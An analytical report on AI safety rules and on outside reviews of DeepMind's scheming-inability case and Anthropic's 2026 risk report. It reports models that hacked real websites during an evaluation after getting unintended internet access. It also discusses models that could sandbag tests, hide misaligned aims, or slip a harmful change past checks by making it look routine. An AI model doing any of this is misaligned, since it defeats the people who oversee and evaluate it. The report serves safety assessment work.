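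The committee admires the AI Security Institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. Companies can decline to give it a model before release, and they don't have to act if its assessment is worse than their own. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. It suggests that Britain may need, among other measures, a law requiring developers to prevent harm.

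These gaps depend on each other. A duty to supply evidence achieves little if nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, or if the regulator can't refuse approval when the evidence is inadequate. Britain already combines all of these for nuclear plants. The comparison is limited because a nuclear plant in Britain can't move abroad, while American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models. Britain could require evidence before a model is sold there, but that wouldn't stop people from downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The committee lists the lack of safeguards for these irreversible releases as a separate gap.

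Its report doesn't bind the government, and several of the company rules below could change as quickly as Anthropic's did:

| Rule | What happens when evidence is missing | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Stronger safeguards, and an implied pause if the company lacks them | Combined, with an escape clause |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | The risk report should describe the uncertainty, and release can go ahead | Graded, with fixed safeguards for chemical and biological risks but no general cut-off |
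| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company can treat the model as "High" and add safeguards | Combined |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | No run without a written argument, any senior reviewer can veto, and an unanswered alert pauses the run | Combined, with all-or-nothing pauses |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No general release above a critical level until a company body accepts the safety case | Combined |
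| EU code of practice | A signatory cannot justify going ahead, and the Commission can intervene | Combined, with criteria the company sets |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A violation only if the company fails to disclose or breaks its own framework | All-or-nothing for disclosure, none for safety |
| Illinois's law | As in California and New York, with an outside auditor from 2028 | All-or-nothing for disclosure and audits |
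| Proposed US evaluation by CAISI | Release goes ahead after the deadline | None that can stop a release |
| Commons committee's proposals | Developers would need evidence before release, and the state could halt a model | Combined, if the government also defines acceptable risk |

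## Two AI safety arguments under outside review

Under most of these rules, a company decides whether its own evidence is good enough. In 2026, outsiders published reviews of two companies' safety arguments and held them to different standards. The reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case declined to say how much confidence it deserved, because its logic had too many gaps. METR questioned some of the methods in an Anthropic risk report but still judged how large the risk was.

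### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, DeepMind researchers published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when people used it inside the company. This is an inability argument, so they did not have to show that the model's aims were good. It has two branches:

- **What severe harm requires.** A misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in.
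- **What the model lacks.** Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough stealth or did not have enough situational awareness.

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing, so the two sets of tests back each other up. Suppose that after seeing the results, a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has each ability, stealth and awareness. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has both is only 9%. But nothing backs up the claim that severe harm requires both. A reviewer who is 70% sure of that claim can draw only about 64% confidence from the whole argument, and perfect test results would raise that only to 70%.

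### What the reviewers could and could not accept

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months (about four person-months in total). They used Assurance 2.0, which checks an argument's logic before grading confidence in it. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, helped design the review. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was not safe.

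The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also assumed that the case supported a real deployment decision and held it to the rigour such a decision would require.

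DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth depends on the claim that people under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million.

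At both companies, someone had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks missed an error without anyone needing to hide it. A misaligned AI with similar access might only have to make a harmful change look routine.

The CrowdStrike example is much stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both failures were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would get past the same checks, though checks that miss an honest error could easily miss a deliberate one that looks the same. DeepMind might also reply that CrowdStrike's failure was not severe enough to count, since it had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity, a much higher bar than $2 billion. Whether the example refutes DeepMind's claim therefore depends on the meaning of "severe", which DeepMind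 did not define.

The evidence on situational awareness had a similar weakness. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that an AI needs at least a basic level of it to cause severe harm. The reviewers thought these works showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that "basic" was the right threshold.

For the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. That is the idea behind a likelihood ratio, but they gave verbal grades because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped:

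| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

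The tests are weaker evidence about deployment partly because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that the tested one lacked. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. A sandbagging model would deliberately fail both sets of tests, so the results would no longer corroborate each other and the 9% figure above would be too low.

The reviewers also pointed out that the case could stop being valid. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, which DeepMind was working to add because they make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the case what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

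The reviewers did not assess confidence in the top-level claim, because doing so is normally most useful once an argument is logically valid and its defeaters have been addressed. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but had not estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers add that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case very early and asked for the missing documents before going further. That would have saved much of the four person-months, an advantage of an all-or-nothing standard, but DeepMind would have learned only which documents were missing. By carrying on, the reviewers also found the CrowdStrike example and developed three arguments against relying on the case.

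### How Anthropic's claims combine

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content. The report covers models that existed on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal-only model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight ways a model could deliberately contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government. The report makes eight main claims about these dangers, most of which include a verbal grade such as "low" or "very unlikely".

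Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It calls the unknown kind "pervasive" if it would appear in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in narrow ones. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

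The claims supply grades for these factors, sometimes for two at once:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

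Adding the three rows gives the risk from misalignment that arises naturally and acts in one of the eight ways. Claim 7 is that the list of eight is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment someone engineers on purpose is low.

Verbal grades make the product imprecise. If a "very unlikely" chance of pervasive misalignment could mean 1% to 10%, and a "somewhat likely" chance of preventing the harm could mean 50% to 70%, then the chance that misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm is between 0.3% and 5%, about a 17-fold range.

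Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", although this claim does not appear in the formula. Anthropic has not seen pervasive misalignment in its models, but that is reassuring only if the models could not hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

If one claim in a safety argument is false, two factors in the risk estimate can both be too low. Suppose that, if models cannot hide their aims, pervasive misalignment has a 2% chance of existing and 40% of its harm would go unprevented. The expected harm is then 0.8% of the possible harm. If models can hide their aims, the chance might be 10% and the unprevented share 90%, which makes the expected harm 9% of the possible harm, about 11 times as much.

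Claim 3 has the same problem. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- Experience with earlier models makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The details of how Anthropic trained the new models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The new models' alignment tests make it "unlikely".

Together these are supposed to make pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, multiplying the four figures gives about 0.5%. But if the same mistake would undermine all four, the figure could be as high as 20%. The experience with earlier models and the alignment tests could both be misleading for the same reason, since a model able to hide its aims could have deceived Anthropic in both.

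Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if things went wrong. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. He also rejects Claim 6, because pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is unlikely to have been mitigated.

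Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. According to a news story carried by the investment site Webull, the company said its arguments would probably support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This is a sensible way to allow for flaws in the argument itself, the problem that Ord and colleagues raised. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already rates one part of the risk "low" in Claim 8, so the total could not have been lower anyway.

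Another of Anthropic's ratings was too favourable. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. Admitting the mistake makes the report more credible, but the mistake also shows that a rating can depend on a flawed safeguard for most of a year.

### METR's two reviews

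METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. The access and publication terms differed between the two, and from those of the DeepMind review:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | The company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case, April 2026 | The published case and a few clarifications | A chance to comment on a draft |
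| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

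METR's agreement is some evidence, because METR could have disagreed. However, a reviewer who sees only the company's report can test its reasoning but must take most of the facts on trust. If Anthropic had missed a sign of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues would have had no records of their own in which to find it. The veto is another weakness, because the public would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked.

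The November review had much better evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material, and it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The review informed readers better than METR's companion assessment of the speed-up, from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

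METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", whereas Anthropic had judged that they had not.

These two findings are compatible. Anthropic set the threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, but a catastrophe would require something else as well, such as people losing control of the accelerated research. The threshold is also meant to serve as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

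Suppose there is a 40% chance that the models had crossed the threshold. Suppose too that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if they had and 0.1% if they had not. The overall risk is then:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.46%

Even someone certain that the models had crossed the threshold would put the risk at only 1%. METR could therefore be quite unsure whether they had crossed it and still be confident that the risk was low. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. By the earlier threshold formula, a 0.46% risk would be acceptable if the possible loss were 50 times the benefit, but not if it were 1,000 times.

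METR had raised a related point about Anthropic's previous risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. By November, METR thought an acceleration large enough to matter might already have happened.

METR's doubt would have been enough to require stronger safeguards under Anthropic's original rule-out tests, but in a graded report the rating can stay at "low" despite the same doubt.

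### Swapping the standards

DeepMind's case could pass a graded test for a decision with little at stake. Suppose the company wants to let ten researchers use Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft code, with no access to live systems and a person checking every change. If the possible loss is ten times the benefit, the reviewer can accept up to a 9.1% chance of danger. Starting from the 10% used for an untested model in earlier examples, the reviewer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so even "weak" support should be enough.

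Restricting the model's access also answers much of the CrowdStrike objection, which depends on someone being able to change a critical system. The same evidence would probably not justify using the model throughout Google, where it might be able to change products that billions of people use. If the possible loss were 50 times the benefit, the likelihood ratio would have to be above 5.5. DeepMind would also have to define severe harm before anyone could estimate the loss.

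Anthropic's report would almost certainly fail the review that DeepMind's case went through, starting with Claim 1. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from tests, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may be better at hiding things than it thinks. Under Assurance 2.0, Claim 1 would have no support until someone dealt with those defeaters. The report's verbal grades would not be the reason it failed, because "pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" is either true or false, and a strict reviewer could accept it if the evidence were good enough.

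Claim 7 would be just as hard to defend. Mowshowitz argues that a list of eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic designed its precautions with those eight in mind. Anthropic's definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes, so a faulty update like CrowdStrike's would fall outside this part of its report. The reviewers of DeepMind's case were unsure whether it covered mistakes and warned that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm.

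A strict reviewer would therefore have rejected an argument whose conclusion METR accepted. The strict reviewer's objection, that Anthropic had not proved its conclusion, would be compatible with METR's judgment that the conclusion was probably true.

A DeepMind executive could learn from the April review that the company needed to define severe harm, describe the system and its oversight, and look for signs of sandbagging. But the executive would still not know how dangerous the reviewers thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was, or whether it was safe to keep using it in the meantime. Anthropic's executives learned that METR, an informed outsider, also considered the risk low, and that they might already have passed a warning point they had chosen. Because METR did not put a number on "low", they could not compare its judgement with a limit on acceptable risk.

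Both reviews came too late to affect the decisions they examined, whichever standard the reviewers used. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card dates from June 2025, ten months before the review of its safety case. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date for which Anthropic had assessed its models, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime.

The different results can't be credited to the standards alone, because the reviews also differed in the company, the kind of claim, the reviewers' access and their attitude. DeepMind's reviewers set out to find fault, while METR set out to assess the risk. METR might have been harsher if it had seen only a published paper, and some of the gaps might have closed if DeepMind had shared its internal records.

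Two cases would be too few to show which standard works better, even if the cases were otherwise equal. Suppose one standard leads to the right decision 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and researchers try each standard on one case. The better standard would appear better only 32% of the time, the worse one would appear better 12% of the time, and they would tie the remaining 56%. Researchers would also need to know which decisions were right, and in these two cases they don't. Neither company's models have led to a catastrophe, but that would be the most likely outcome even if the risk was 1% or 10%.
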